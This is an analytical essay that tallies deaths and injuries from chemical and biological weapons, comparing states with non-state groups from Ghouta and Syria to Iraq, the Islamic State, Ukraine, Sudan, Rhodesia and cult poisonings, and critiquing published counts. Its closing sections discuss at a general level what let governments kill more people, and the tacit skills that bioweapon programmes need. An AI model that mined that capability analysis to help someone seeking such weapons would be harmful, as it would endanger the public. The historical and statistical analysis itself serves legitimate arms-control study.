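Early estimates of the death toll differed by a factor of four. American intelligence estimated 1,429 deaths, but the American government never explained how it reached such an exact number. British intelligence estimated at least 350. Médecins sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported, a minimum figure because it leaves out people who died at home or went elsewhere.

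The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 1,144 dead in this attack, and Schneider and Lütkefend say more than 1,000. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, gives an estimate of roughly 1,400. That is inconsistent with Honeyman and colleagues' total of 1,514 for the whole war, since it would leave only about 114 deaths for all the other attacks combined, and medical workers counted 188 from chlorine alone. The Network's figure fits the total much better, and a toll of between 1,000 and 1,200 is the most plausible. On the Network's figures, this attack caused three-quarters of the war's deaths from chemical weapons.

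Assad's government denied responsibility for the Ghouta attack, and Russia blamed insurgents. The strongest evidence against these claims before 2026 came from the rockets. Schneider and Lütkefend report that government forces had fired the same design before and after Ghouta, with both chemical and ordinary explosive warheads, and that in 2017 foreign reporters visited a factory near Latakia that made them. No investigator has shown that any insurgent group had the sarin or the rockets for an attack on this scale.

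### The disarmament deal

The Ghouta attack crossed what President Barack Obama had called a "red line" a year earlier, and American air strikes seemed close. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed instead that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's declared stockpile was gone by August 2014, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

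About 90 per cent of the attacks in GPPi's count came after Ghouta. At least 89 per cent of all the attacks used chlorine, which the deal could not remove because Syria needed it for ordinary purposes such as treating water. Chlorine killed far fewer people than sarin. According to the medical workers whose figures GPPi used, chlorine directly killed 188 people and injured more than 5,000.

The deal therefore looks like a partial success at limiting deaths but a failure at preventing attacks. By the Network's count, fewer than 400 of the 1,514 deaths occurred in attacks other than Ghouta. The deal may not fully explain this. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that chlorine suited the government partly because attacks that killed few people seldom made international news, so the government might have preferred it even without the deal.

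The Syrian government also kept or rebuilt some of its ability to use sarin. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people, and the United States fired missiles at a government airbase. A year later a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed at least 43, and the United States, Britain and France struck government sites. Attacks became rare after that. The strikes may have deterred the government, but it had also just recaptured Eastern Ghouta and had fewer opposition towns left to attack.

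### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former insurgent leader, opened sites and archives to inspectors. Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that more than 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations by then and had found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. They had resolved only seven of 26 questions about the original declaration, and the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

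That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites on the northern coast and in central Syria. The Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used at Ghouta, according to Fenix Insight. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the finds included rockets of the type used at Ghouta and called them a "momentous discovery" (UN Geneva, 2026). The new government has a motive to blame Assad, but the inspectors took part in the search.

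The rockets strengthen the case that Assad's forces carried out the Ghouta attack, though they do not show who ordered it. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria says it has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, which may eventually help establish responsibility.

In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision in Syria since 2014. Reuters reported in *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) that this mission dealt with unfilled munitions and equipment, and that Syria had declared another production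 facility and arrested 18 suspects. Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

Syria's account of its chemical weapons will probably never be complete. Its ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israel had bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Israel said it did so to keep the weapons from "radicals". The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* warn that other remnants may be vulnerable to theft, which could give an armed group a government's weapons.

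### Chlorine bombs in Iraq

In 2006 and 2007 Iraqi insurgents, mainly al-Qaeda in Iraq, attacked soldiers, police and civilians with bombs that also released chlorine. Honeyman and colleagues count 15 attacks, with 115 people killed and more than 850 injured. They separately list three al-Qaeda chlorine bombings in 2007 that killed 23 and injured 380. These bombings are probably part of the same campaign, so adding the two entries would count some victims twice.

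The 115 deaths include people killed by the explosions. The Syrian chlorine attacks allow a rough estimate of how many died from the gas, because GPPi's figure for those attacks counts only deaths from gas.

| Campaign | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi insurgents, 2006 to 2007 | 15 | 115, from blast and gas | 7.7 |
| Chlorine attacks in Syria, 2012 to 2018 | About 300 | 188, from gas only | 0.6 |

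If the Iraqi gas had been as deadly as the Syrian gas, it would have killed about ten people in the 15 attacks. This comparison is crude because the bombs carried different amounts of chlorine and hit different kinds of places, but American officers in Iraq also thought the explosions had caused most of the deaths. The chlorine injured many people who were not hurt by the blasts, so the attacks count as mass-casualty events even if the gas killed few.

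### The Islamic State

The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had relied on truck bombs for its chemical attacks. The Islamic State's chemical attacks became more advanced once it ruled territory. It captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq, reported in 2021 that the group had used laboratories at Mosul University for a chemical weapons programme and tested agents on prisoners. By 2015 the group was firing shells filled with mustard agent at Kurdish fighters and Syrian towns.

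The harm was small for a group with so many resources. Honeyman and colleagues list a 2016 attack near Kirkuk that killed one person and injured 600, and smoke from burning sulphur stocks that injured 1,500. The smoke is a doubtful case because fighters set fire to the sulphur plant, near Mosul, as Iraqi troops approached, perhaps to slow them down, and the wind carried the fumes over nearby towns. Excluding it removes more than two-thirds of the injuries in these two events.

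The group behaved like a government in some ways. It had salaried specialists, captured laboratories and artillery, and it experimented on prisoners, as Japan's Unit 731 had done. It also used gas alongside ordinary shelling, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Its move from truck bombs to mustard shells fits Binder's argument that insurgents are often better placed than terrorist cells to develop such weapons.

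But the Islamic State had far less chemical capability than the Syrian government. It had no sarin, and it accounted for only eight of the 336 attacks in GPPi's count, although it held a large part of Syria for three years. Syria's government had spent decades building its programme, while the Islamic State had to start from what it found in Mosul, under constant air attack. Its chemical attacks largely ended in 2017, when it lost the city.

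The Islamic State had even less success away from its territory. Binder counts 36 non-state plots between 2015 and 2020 that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped, and links the rise in such plots to the group's foreign operations. In Sydney in 2017, a cell taking directions from Syria gave up a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plan before police intervened. This suggests that the group's success with chemical weapons depended more on holding cities than on sending instructions.

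### Illness at girls' schools

Some of the largest groups of injuries attributed to non-state attackers since 2003 may not have been caused by attacks. Honeyman and colleagues report that insurgents in Afghanistan poisoned more than 2,600 schoolchildren and staff between 2010 and 2013, and that 358 gas attacks on girls' schools in Iran made more than 3,000 students ill in 2022 and 2023. The World Health Organization examined some of the Afghan cases in 2012 and thought the most likely cause was mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through fear. Iranian officials gave conflicting explanations and never convincingly identified an attacker.

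The girls in both countries faced a real threat, since the Taliban had attacked many schools and some Iranian hardliners opposed educating girls. Some of the children may have been poisoned. But the cases total more than 5,600 injuries, half as many as chemical attacks caused in the whole Syrian war, and they should be counted separately from confirmed attacks.

### Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemicals against Ukrainian troops since the full-scale invasion of 2022, mostly irritants such as tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches by October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. That is nearly 30 times the number of attacks GPPi confirmed in Syria, but a single grenade dropped on a trench may count as a breach.

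In May 2024 the OPCW said that neither Russia nor Ukraine had sufficiently substantiated its accusations against the other. Its laboratories have since found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil from the front line, and three OPCW reports have confirmed violations. The reports did not cover who was responsible, because Ukraine had asked for technical help, not a ruling on blame. The UK government backed Ukraine's later request that the OPCW identify the perpetrators.

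Some governments have made stronger claims than the OPCW about Russia's use of chemicals in Ukraine. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as well as tear gas. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in July 2025 that Russia was escalating its use of chemicals. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to these chemicals and said that more than 2,500 soldiers had reported symptoms. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of the same. The use of tear gas is well established, and Russia is very likely responsible. The evidence for chloropicrin relies more on unpublished government intelligence.

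The count of three deaths understates the harm, because irritants can drive soldiers out of cover and into gunfire, and casualty counts would normally attribute those deaths to the guns. Binder's non-state data also include attacks in Ukraine and Russia, which are separate from the Russian army's alleged chemical use. Every attack START recorded from 2021 took place in those two countries.

### Sudan

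The case against Sudan's army is weaker. In May 2025 the United States announced that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. American sanctions took effect in June. The public announcement did not say where the attacks happened, which chemical the army used or how many people it harmed. The New York Times had earlier reported, citing American officials, that the army had used chlorine at least twice in remote areas.

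Sudan's government denied the accusation and set up a committee to investigate it. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 published an investigation of images that appeared to show chlorine containers dropped near an oil refinery north of Khartoum. This gives the American claim some independent support, but the OPCW had published no finding on the case by the end of 2025. Its director-general called the growing number of allegations worldwide "of great concern" in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (October 2025).

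Accusations against Sudan warrant caution. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with missiles, claiming it was linked to nerve agent production, but the evidence proved thin. In 2016 Amnesty International alleged that government forces had carried out at least 30 probable chemical attacks in Darfur and that between 200 and 250 people may have died. Investigators could not reach the area, and the OPCW said it could not draw conclusions from the evidence it had. If Amnesty was right, those attacks killed more people than chlorine did in the whole Syrian war.

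## The shares under different counting rules

States have caused more than 99 per cent of the recorded deaths from chemical and biological weapons since 1915 if the Nazi gas chambers are included, and about 97 per cent if they are not. Since 1990 their share is about 73 per cent, and most of those deaths were in the attack on Ghouta. Non-state attackers have deliberately killed only four more people with germs and toxins than states have since 1945.

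No published count seems to cover both states and non-state actors by the same method. The shares below therefore compare separate counts, some of which need correcting first.

### What the published totals contain

The largest published total comes from Honeyman and colleagues, who list 121 chemical incidents between about 10,000 BCE and October 2023, with at least 2,930,769 deaths and 2,110,360 injuries. All the deaths they quantify occurred in 1914 or later, so the total can be used as a modern count.

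The total in Honeyman and colleagues' review is about 1.17 million deaths too high. The rows of their table add up to within 37 deaths of that total only if the Iran–Iraq War contributes 700,000 and the Syrian civil war 500,000. Those figures are estimates of all deaths in the two wars, most of them from bullets and explosives. Elsewhere, the review attributes 30,000 Iranian and 1,514 Syrian deaths to chemicals. Using these numbers lowers the total to about 1.76 million, including 1.6 million deaths in the gas chambers. The total is also inconsistent, because it leaves out the 1,353,000 war deaths that the table mentions for Vietnam.

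The rows for non-state and unidentified attackers add up to only about 1,630 deaths. Jonestown accounts for 913 of them, and another 350 are probably injuries entered in the column for deaths. The table lists 350 dead and nobody injured for one chlorine bombing in Iraq in March 2007, while the text gives 23 dead and 380 injured for al-Qaeda's chlorine bombings that year.

The injury total has similar problems. It includes the 700,000 American veterans of the Gulf War but none of the people injured in Syria. The table marks the number injured there as unknown, although the text gives more than 11,200. For the illness at Iranian girls' schools, the text gives more than 3,000 students and the table gives 13,000.

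START has the best figures on non-state attackers. Binder reports that its main database holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including plots that attackers abandoned or police stopped. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The chemical, biological and radiological agents themselves killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845. Only 65 of the 284 are known to have killed anyone that way. START's trial database of ordinary crimes adds 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries.

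The paper *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* gives higher numbers for terrorism. It reports 390 incidents between 1970 and 2018, with 930 deaths and 14,167 injuries. Chemicals caused 921 of the deaths. The data come from the Global Terrorism Database, which covers terrorist attacks of all kinds but excludes violence by states.

No comparable database exists for biological attacks by states. Carus judges that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians killed by Japanese forces, but the published summary of Carus's work gives no total. Carus also finds that the known uses since 1945 were no more advanced than German sabotage in the First World War.

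### Why one database gives both 546 and 980 deaths

A medical paper published in 2023 also used START's main database, but it reported 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries. Using 980 deaths instead of 546 nearly doubles the non-state death toll since 1990.

The database's growth cannot explain the gap, because the latest version has the most events but the lower death toll. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced an early version in *Pick Your POICN*, with 517 events up to 2017. The 2023 paper used 565 events up to 2020, and Binder's latest figures cover 593 up to 2024.

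The two counts probably differ because the 2023 paper added up all the deaths recorded for each event, while Binder leaves out people killed by explosions. The chlorine bombings in Iraq could account for about 100 of the 434 deaths in the gap. START's staff also revised old records between versions, which may explain some of the rest.

Honeyman and colleagues have the same difficulty. They list the six deaths in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing under hydrogen cyanide, although the explosion killed the victims. Under tear gas, they list 65 deaths in a 1999 attack by the FARC, an insurgent group, on a Colombian naval base and army barracks. Ordinary weapons probably killed most of those people, because tear gas seldom kills in the open.

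The figure of 546 is better for comparison with Syria, where the main counts are also meant to include only deaths from gas. It is probably somewhat low, because START has no death toll for some attacks. The figure of 980 can serve as a rough upper limit for the same events.

### Nine counting rules

The table below uses low estimates for states wherever historians disagree, so states' true share is probably higher in most rows. For non-state actors, it begins with START's count of 546 deaths.

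| Counting rule | States | Non-state actors | States' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths since 1915 | About 2.54 million | 1,485 | 99.9% |
| Deaths since 1915, without the gas chambers | About 42,800 | 1,485 | 97% |
| Deaths since 1980 | About 9,700 | 572 | 94% |
| Deaths since 1990 | 1,514 | 546 | 73% |
| Injuries since 1990 | 11,200 | 5,845 | 66% |
| Attacks since 1990 | 217 to 328 | 284 | 43% to 54% |
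| Biological deaths since 1915, attacks only | About 131 | 5 | 96% |
| Biological deaths since 1945, attacks only | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Biological deaths since 1945, with accidents | 70 | 5 | 93% |

The figure of 42,800 for states combines these estimates:

- 30,000 deaths in the First World War
- 2,086 from Japanese gas in China
- 5,000 Iranians in the war with Iraq
- 3,200 at Halabja
- 1,514 in Syria
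- 980 from Japan's germ programme, made up of 850 people who died in experiments and about 130 who died in attacks on named towns

The gas chambers add about 2.5 million deaths to the state total. The non-state total of 1,485 is the sum of START's 546, the 913 at Jonestown, seven Americans killed in 1982 by painkillers that someone had laced with cyanide, and 19 people whom an unidentified group killed with poison in an attack on police in the Philippines in 1987. Without the gas chambers, states caused 42,780 of 44,265 deaths, or 97 per cent.

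This sum counts several campaigns as zero because nobody has a reliable death toll for them. The largest may be Italy's in Ethiopia. Egypt used gas against royalist forces in Yemen between 1963 and 1967, and the Red Cross documented some of the injuries. Honeyman and colleagues report several hundred injuries and deaths in Yemen in their text, but 1,400 deaths and 900 injuries in their table. They list Libya's use of mustard gas in Chad in 1987 and alleged Soviet attacks in Afghanistan without casualty figures.

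Using the higher estimates for the same wars and adding Ethiopia and Yemen raises the states' toll to about 153,000 deaths and their share to 99 per cent. The germ campaigns in China could add thousands more deaths or, on the highest estimates, several hundred thousand. The number of people killed by states is therefore very uncertain, but their share of the deaths barely changes. Even at the low estimate, states have killed about 29 people for every one killed by non-state actors.

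The total since 1980 depends mostly on which estimates are used for Iraq. The low estimates of 5,000 Iranians and 3,200 people at Halabja, together with the Syrian deaths, make 9,714, and the states' share is 94 per cent. If gas killed 30,000 Iranians and 5,000 people at Halabja, the share rises to 98 per cent.

### Since 1990 the result depends on one attack

The Syrian government's 1,514 victims and the 546 deaths START counts total 2,060, so the Syrian government accounts for 73 per cent. Assassinations that Honeyman and colleagues attribute to the Russian and North Korean governments add only seven deaths, which barely changes the share.

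States still account for a majority of deaths under most changes to the non-state figure. Their share falls to 71 per cent if START's 64 criminal deaths are included, and to 61 per cent if the non-state figure is 980 instead of 546. Using the 930 deaths from the Global Terrorism Database gives 62 per cent, although that count begins in 1970.

The states' share depends more on Ghouta, and would be 40 per cent without the 1,144 deaths there. Doubt about the exact toll matters less, because counting only the 355 deaths that hospitals reported would still give states 57 per cent of the total.

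The non-state total is much less concentrated. The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 or 14 people, less than 3 per cent of the 546, and the 65 deadly attacks killed an average of about eight people each. States have caused most of the deaths since 1990, but that majority comes from one government, and largely from one attack. Over the whole century, the state majority comes from several governments and many campaigns.

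### Injuries and numbers of attacks

States also caused about 66 per cent of the injuries since 1990, but this result is weaker. It compares 11,200 people injured in Syria with START's count of 5,845 people injured by non-state actors. The Islamic State caused 132 of the Syrian injuries, and counting those as non-state changes the share by less than one percentage point.

The shares depend on who counts as injured, especially in Tokyo. START's total is too small to include the 5,000 or more people who went to hospital there as well as the roughly 850 injured by chlorine bombings in Iraq and the 600 injured in one attack near Kirkuk. START probably used a figure closer to the 1,038 Tokyo patients whom doctors classed as moderately ill or worse. If everyone who sought care counts, the non-state total rises to about 10,600 and the states' share falls to 51 per cent. Including START's 3,180 criminal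 injuries also lowers that share to 45 per cent.

The illnesses at girls' schools could shift the result further. If attackers poisoned 13,000 Iranian students, those injuries alone would outnumber all the recorded injuries from chemical attacks in Syria. But the cause of the illnesses is unknown and the review's two numbers for them differ by a factor of four, so they are too uncertain to decide the comparison.

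Non-state actors also have the larger share if the Global Terrorism Database's 14,167 injuries over 49 years are compared only with the 11,200 from the war in Syria, which leaves states with 44 per cent. But a count that begins in 1970 must also include Halabja, where at least 7,000 people were injured, and this raises the states' share to 56 per cent. Honeyman and colleagues also report tens of thousands of long-term injuries from Iraq's attacks on Iran, so states were well ahead over the longer period.

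Counting attacks doesn't clearly show whether states or non-state actors are responsible for more. Honeyman and colleagues attribute 217 attacks in Syria to the government, while the Global Public Policy Institute attributes 328. START lists 284 non-state attacks worldwide. States therefore account for 43 or 54 per cent of the combined total, depending on which Syrian count is used. Adding the 48 attacks in START's criminal database lowers the state share to 40 or 50 per cent.

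Such counts also give equal weight to very different events, such as a Syrian helicopter dropping chlorine on a town and a letter that never reached its target. START's count of 284 includes failed attempts and 22 attacks by opponents of abortion, and only 159 appear to have injured anyone. If Ukraine's allegations are correct and each of the 10,000 breaches it reports is an attack, Russia alone accounts for almost all the attacks since 1990, yet it has killed few people with the gas itself.

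The 121 incidents in the review are not a count of attacks either, because Honeyman and colleagues treat the whole Syrian war as one incident and the poisoning of a single Russian journalist in Munich as another.

### Biological weapons after 1945

The states' share of deaths from biological weapons depends heavily on the start date. If the count begins in 1915, Japan's attacks in China put states far ahead. The roughly 130 documented deaths from these attacks in named towns alone are about 26 times the toll of the anthrax letters. Including the Zhejiang campaign, which probably killed thousands of Chinese civilians, would raise the states' share to more than 99 per cent.

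If the count begins after the Second World War, only one documented deliberate killing with a germ or toxin is clearly the work of a state, the 1978 murder of Georgi Markov with ricin. The anthrax letters killed five people, so non-state actors account for five of the six deaths. Using the 2023 paper's figure of 19 deaths in events involving biological agents lowers the states' share from 17 to 5 per cent.

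These totals are too small to support a general conclusion. The letters outweigh everything else only because so few people have died in documented attacks of this kind. Counting the letters as a state attack, because the anthrax came from a government laboratory, would attribute every death to states.

Including accidents in weapons programmes also reverses the result. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also describes the deaths of three workers infected at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1951, 1959 and 1964, during the American biological weapons programme. Medical records from that programme show 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. With Markov, these accidents bring the states' toll to 70 deaths, or 93 per cent of the total. The true figure is probably higher, since governments hide such accidents.

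### How Rhodesia could change the result

The allegations against Rhodesia's white-minority government are the most serious challenge to the claim that non-state actors have killed more people with biological weapons since 1945 than states have. There are two allegations, and the evidence for them differs.

The evidence that Rhodesian government forces deliberately spread cholera is fairly strong. *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* describes a secret programme, approved at the top of the government, that contaminated water used by guerrillas. By that account, Rhodesia was the first country to use biological weapons deliberately after the 1972 convention. Nobody has a separate death toll for the cholera, but five deaths would give states the majority of deaths since 1945, and deliberately contaminating drinking water could easily have killed that many. Non-state actors are therefore ahead only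 in documented deaths, and states may well have caused more deaths in reality.

The same programme poisoned guerrillas with pesticide and rat poison. The article estimates that chemical and biological agents together killed hundreds to thousands of guerrillas, and may have caused up to 15 per cent of all casualties in the war. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes the results as unknown. Chemical agents would account for most of these deaths, and even 1,000 of them would hardly change the states' 97 per cent share of all deaths since 1915.

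Rhodesia's anthrax epidemic of 1978 to 1984 killed many more people than the letters, but its cause is still in dispute. Wilson, Brediger and colleagues (2016), in *Reanalysis of the anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia, 1978–1984*, report 10,738 human cases and about 200 deaths in three of the five affected provinces, and estimate about 17,200 cases in all. From 1926 to 1977 the country had recorded only 322 cases and 20 deaths. If the government caused the epidemic, states would account for about 98 per cent of deaths from deliberate biological attacks since 1945.

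The epidemic has fed suspicion because it almost entirely spared white-owned farms and seemed to jump 40 to 50 kilometres at a time over land with no reported cases. Wilson and colleagues describe a possible reason why those farms were spared. During the war, cattle vaccination continued mostly on the commercial farms, while veterinary services broke down on the land reserved for African farmers. Other cattle diseases, including rabies and tick-borne infections, also surged on that land, which suggests that the breakdown was enough to let disease spread.

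They also tested the jumps statistically and found four clusters of outbreaks. None was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though one came close, with a p-value of 5.5 per cent. The test was weak because they knew only the month in which each district hospital saw its first case, and the records on cattle had not survived. Wilson and colleagues conclude that nobody has definitively explained the epidemic's unusual features.

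The best evidence for an attack is testimony. A commander of the Selous Scouts, an elite Rhodesian unit, said superiors had ordered the distribution of anthrax, and that he refused because it endangered his men. A senior officer told a UN researcher that special forces were assigned to spread it from aircraft. Such statements show that officials considered anthrax as a weapon, but not that they caused an epidemic across about 250,000 square kilometres. The 2025 article concludes that the outbreak was most likely natural and that the war made it worse, so the table leaves these deaths out.

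Counting the "yellow rain" allegations would have an even greater effect. Honeyman and colleagues list 6,504 deaths in Laos between 1975 and 1983 and 1,014 in Cambodia, which they attribute to Vietnamese and Lao forces. They class the agent in Laos partly as a toxin. If that were correct, states would have caused more than 99.9 per cent of the biological deaths since 1945. But Meselson and other scientists found that the supposed toxin was bee droppings, and Honeyman's review names no other agent. Many of the Hmong, whom Lao and Vietnamese forces were fighting, did die in that war, and some other chemical may have killed some of them, but the evidence for these numbers is too weak to include them.

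### Poisonings within cults

Jonestown accounts for 913, or about three-fifths, of the 1,485 non-state deaths since 1915. Honeyman and colleagues call it a mass suicide, and the Peoples Temple did not attack outsiders with cyanide. But about 300 of the dead were children, who could not have chosen to die, and the group's leaders organised the poisoning.

Jonestown and the gas chambers should be treated the same way. A rule that counts any deliberate mass poisoning includes both, and states then account for 99.9 per cent of the deaths. A rule that counts only attacks on an enemy or the public excludes both. The table's second row excludes the gas chambers but keeps Jonestown. Excluding Jonestown too raises the states' share from 97 to nearly 99 per cent.

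The deaths in Uganda in 2000 are harder to classify. Honeyman and colleagues record them as a poisoning with tea that targeted followers of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, and give no death toll. Many members died in a church fire on 17 March, and police found more bodies buried at other sites. Estimates of the total dead run to about 900, but fire and strangling killed many of them, and nobody has established how many died of poison.

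If all 900 had died of poison, the non-state toll since 1990 would rise to about 1,450 and the states' share would fall to 51 per cent. The true effect is probably much smaller, since the church fire alone killed hundreds. Leaving the case out is also defensible, because its victims, like those at Jonestown, belonged to the group.

### Ordinary murder by poison

A full count of criminal poisonings would change the result more than either cult, but nobody has made one. START's criminal database records 64 deaths, which is a small sample because it covers only about a decade and 62 per cent of its events took place in the United States. START's separate database of individual attackers goes back to 1932 and includes 12 lone criminals who each killed at least five people and together killed 203. Some of these deaths may also be among the 64.

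Since 1990 the Syrian government has killed 968 more people with chemicals than the ideological attackers START counts have, or about 28 more a year over 35 years. People around the world very probably commit more than 28 murders by poison a year, and if they do, a rule that included those murders would put non-state actors ahead.

However, such a rule would answer a different question. A person who poisons a relative for an inheritance uses a toxic chemical to kill, but the crime has little in common with an attack on a city. Honeyman and colleagues are inconsistent, since they include one Indian woman who poisoned six relatives but not thousands of similar murders. The threshold of 50 victims removes almost all these cases but keeps large criminal attacks, which would include the release of gas in Hawaiian nightclubs if it hurt enough people.

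### The Moscow theatre siege

Casualties from the gas used in the 2002 Moscow theatre siege belong in the state total. The text of Honeyman and colleagues' review wrongly attributes the gas to the hostage-takers, but the review's table lists "Russian agents". The text also gives a death toll of 125 to 205, while the table gives 244.

With the lowest toll, states account for 75 per cent of the deaths since 1990 if the siege counts as a state use, and 69 per cent if it counts as a non-state one. With the highest toll, the figures are 76 and 66 per cent.

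The siege fits the definition of chemical weapons use in these counts because Russian forces used a toxic chemical to incapacitate people. Some people would still leave it out because the forces wanted to end a hostage crisis, not kill the audience. The table omits it, which keeps the states' figure low, as the other cautious choices do.

### The 1977 influenza outbreak

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread worldwide and infected millions of people. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* describes human introduction of the virus as near-certain, but the route is unknown. A vaccine trial with live virus may have gone wrong, or the virus may have escaped from a laboratory, possibly one doing weapons research. The paper lists the event as an accident, though it also treats deliberate release as a reasonable theory.

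The outbreak should not count as an attack without evidence that someone intended it. It also does not fit easily into the row that includes accidents, because that row covers only accidents in weapons programmes, not failed vaccine trials. If a weapons laboratory did cause the outbreak, it probably killed many times more people than the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Fort Detrick combined, and this one epidemic would account for almost all deaths from state biological weapons since 1945.

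## Why governments have caused more deaths

Governments have killed more people with these weapons mainly because they had far more poison and used it on people who could not escape or retaliate. They also had larger and better-organised staffs, which mattered most for nerve agents and germs. The reason non-state groups have killed so few people is less clear. A few tried hard and failed, but most never tried, and these explanations lead to different expectations about the future.

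### How the main cases compare

| Case | Quantity of agent | Skill and teamwork | Time free from interference | Could victims escape or reply? | Willing to kill at random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armies, 1915 to 1918 | About 124,000 tons | National chemical industries | The whole war | Partly, with masks and their own gas | Yes, among soldiers |
| Nazi gas chambers | As much as officials wanted | Little chemistry, much organisation | Several years | No | Yes, within the groups they targeted |
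| Japan in China | Enough for up to 2,091 uses of gas | About 10,000 staff in the germ network | More than a decade | Rarely | Yes |
| Iraq in the 1980s | Thousands of tons | State programme with foreign suppliers | Most of the decade | Iranians barely, Kurds not at all | Yes |
| Syrian government | Enough for hundreds of attacks | Decades of work | Many years, despite inspections | Civilians could not reply | Yes |
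| Islamic State | Mustard shells but no sarin | Salaried staff in seized laboratories | About three years, under air attack | Soldiers could, civilians could not | Yes |
| Aum Shinrikyo | One rushed batch for Tokyo | Scientists, but none with the right experience for germs | About five years | Many could leave the trains | Yes |
| Rajneeshees | Small | About a dozen people | About a year | Diners did not know | No, they wanted illness |
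| 2001 anthrax letters | A few envelopes | Probably one trained insider | Two weeks before anyone noticed | Victims did not know | Unclear |

Aum and the Islamic State were as willing to kill strangers as the governments of Iraq and Syria, but they had far smaller quantities of chemical weapons. The armies of the First World War used between one and four tons of gas for every soldier the gas killed. Nerve agents kill in much smaller amounts, but the single batch Aum hurriedly made for its Tokyo attack was still tiny compared with Iraq's stocks.

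Control over the victims mattered more than the quantity of poison. Nazi officials killed most of their gas victims with engine exhaust, which required almost no chemical skill. They depended on police, trains and guarded fences, which non-state groups almost never have. The main exception, the isolated settlement at Jonestown, is also the deadliest non-state case. On the battlefield, masks reduced the toll, and Russian soldiers, who got good masks late, probably died at a higher rate than other gassed soldiers.

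Biological weapons fit this pattern less well. The Soviet programme was the largest but is known to have killed few people, and Japan's commanders lost confidence in the germs they used. States have therefore killed more people mainly because of chemicals and their power over prisoners and civilians, and much less because of success in using disease as a weapon.

### Skills that are hard to write down

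Researchers use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people gain by doing a task and cannot fully explain in writing. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's statement that "we can know more than we can tell". Some tacit knowledge belongs to a team, because no member has all the training the work requires.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, who studied the subject at Cornell University, applied this idea to germ weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she described a Soviet virus institute that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists from a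 nearby university. Experienced weapons scientists trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans, who had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

She also told Hear This Idea that expertise with one disease agent transfers poorly to another. A group that fails with one agent and switches to another has to start almost from the beginning. Aum did this when it moved from botulinum toxin to anthrax and back.

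Written instructions leave out much of this expertise. Vogel studied a 2002 experiment in which researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. According to Jefferson and colleagues, Vogel found that one of the hardest steps depended on a craft-like technique, and that the published method did not indicate the difficulty. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (Vogel, 2013) uses this kind of evidence to explain how American analysts have misjudged biological threats since the 1990s. According to Patel's summary of a talk Vogel gave that year, Vogel's main criticism is that analysts consider the knowledge in documents but overlook knowledge that is not written down.

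Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, give further examples in their discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject. One bird flu experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the article describing it was eight pages long. Skills also disappear when teams break up. The US government had trouble reproducing a foam for its Trident missile warheads in the early 2000s, partly because the specialists who knew how to make it had retired.

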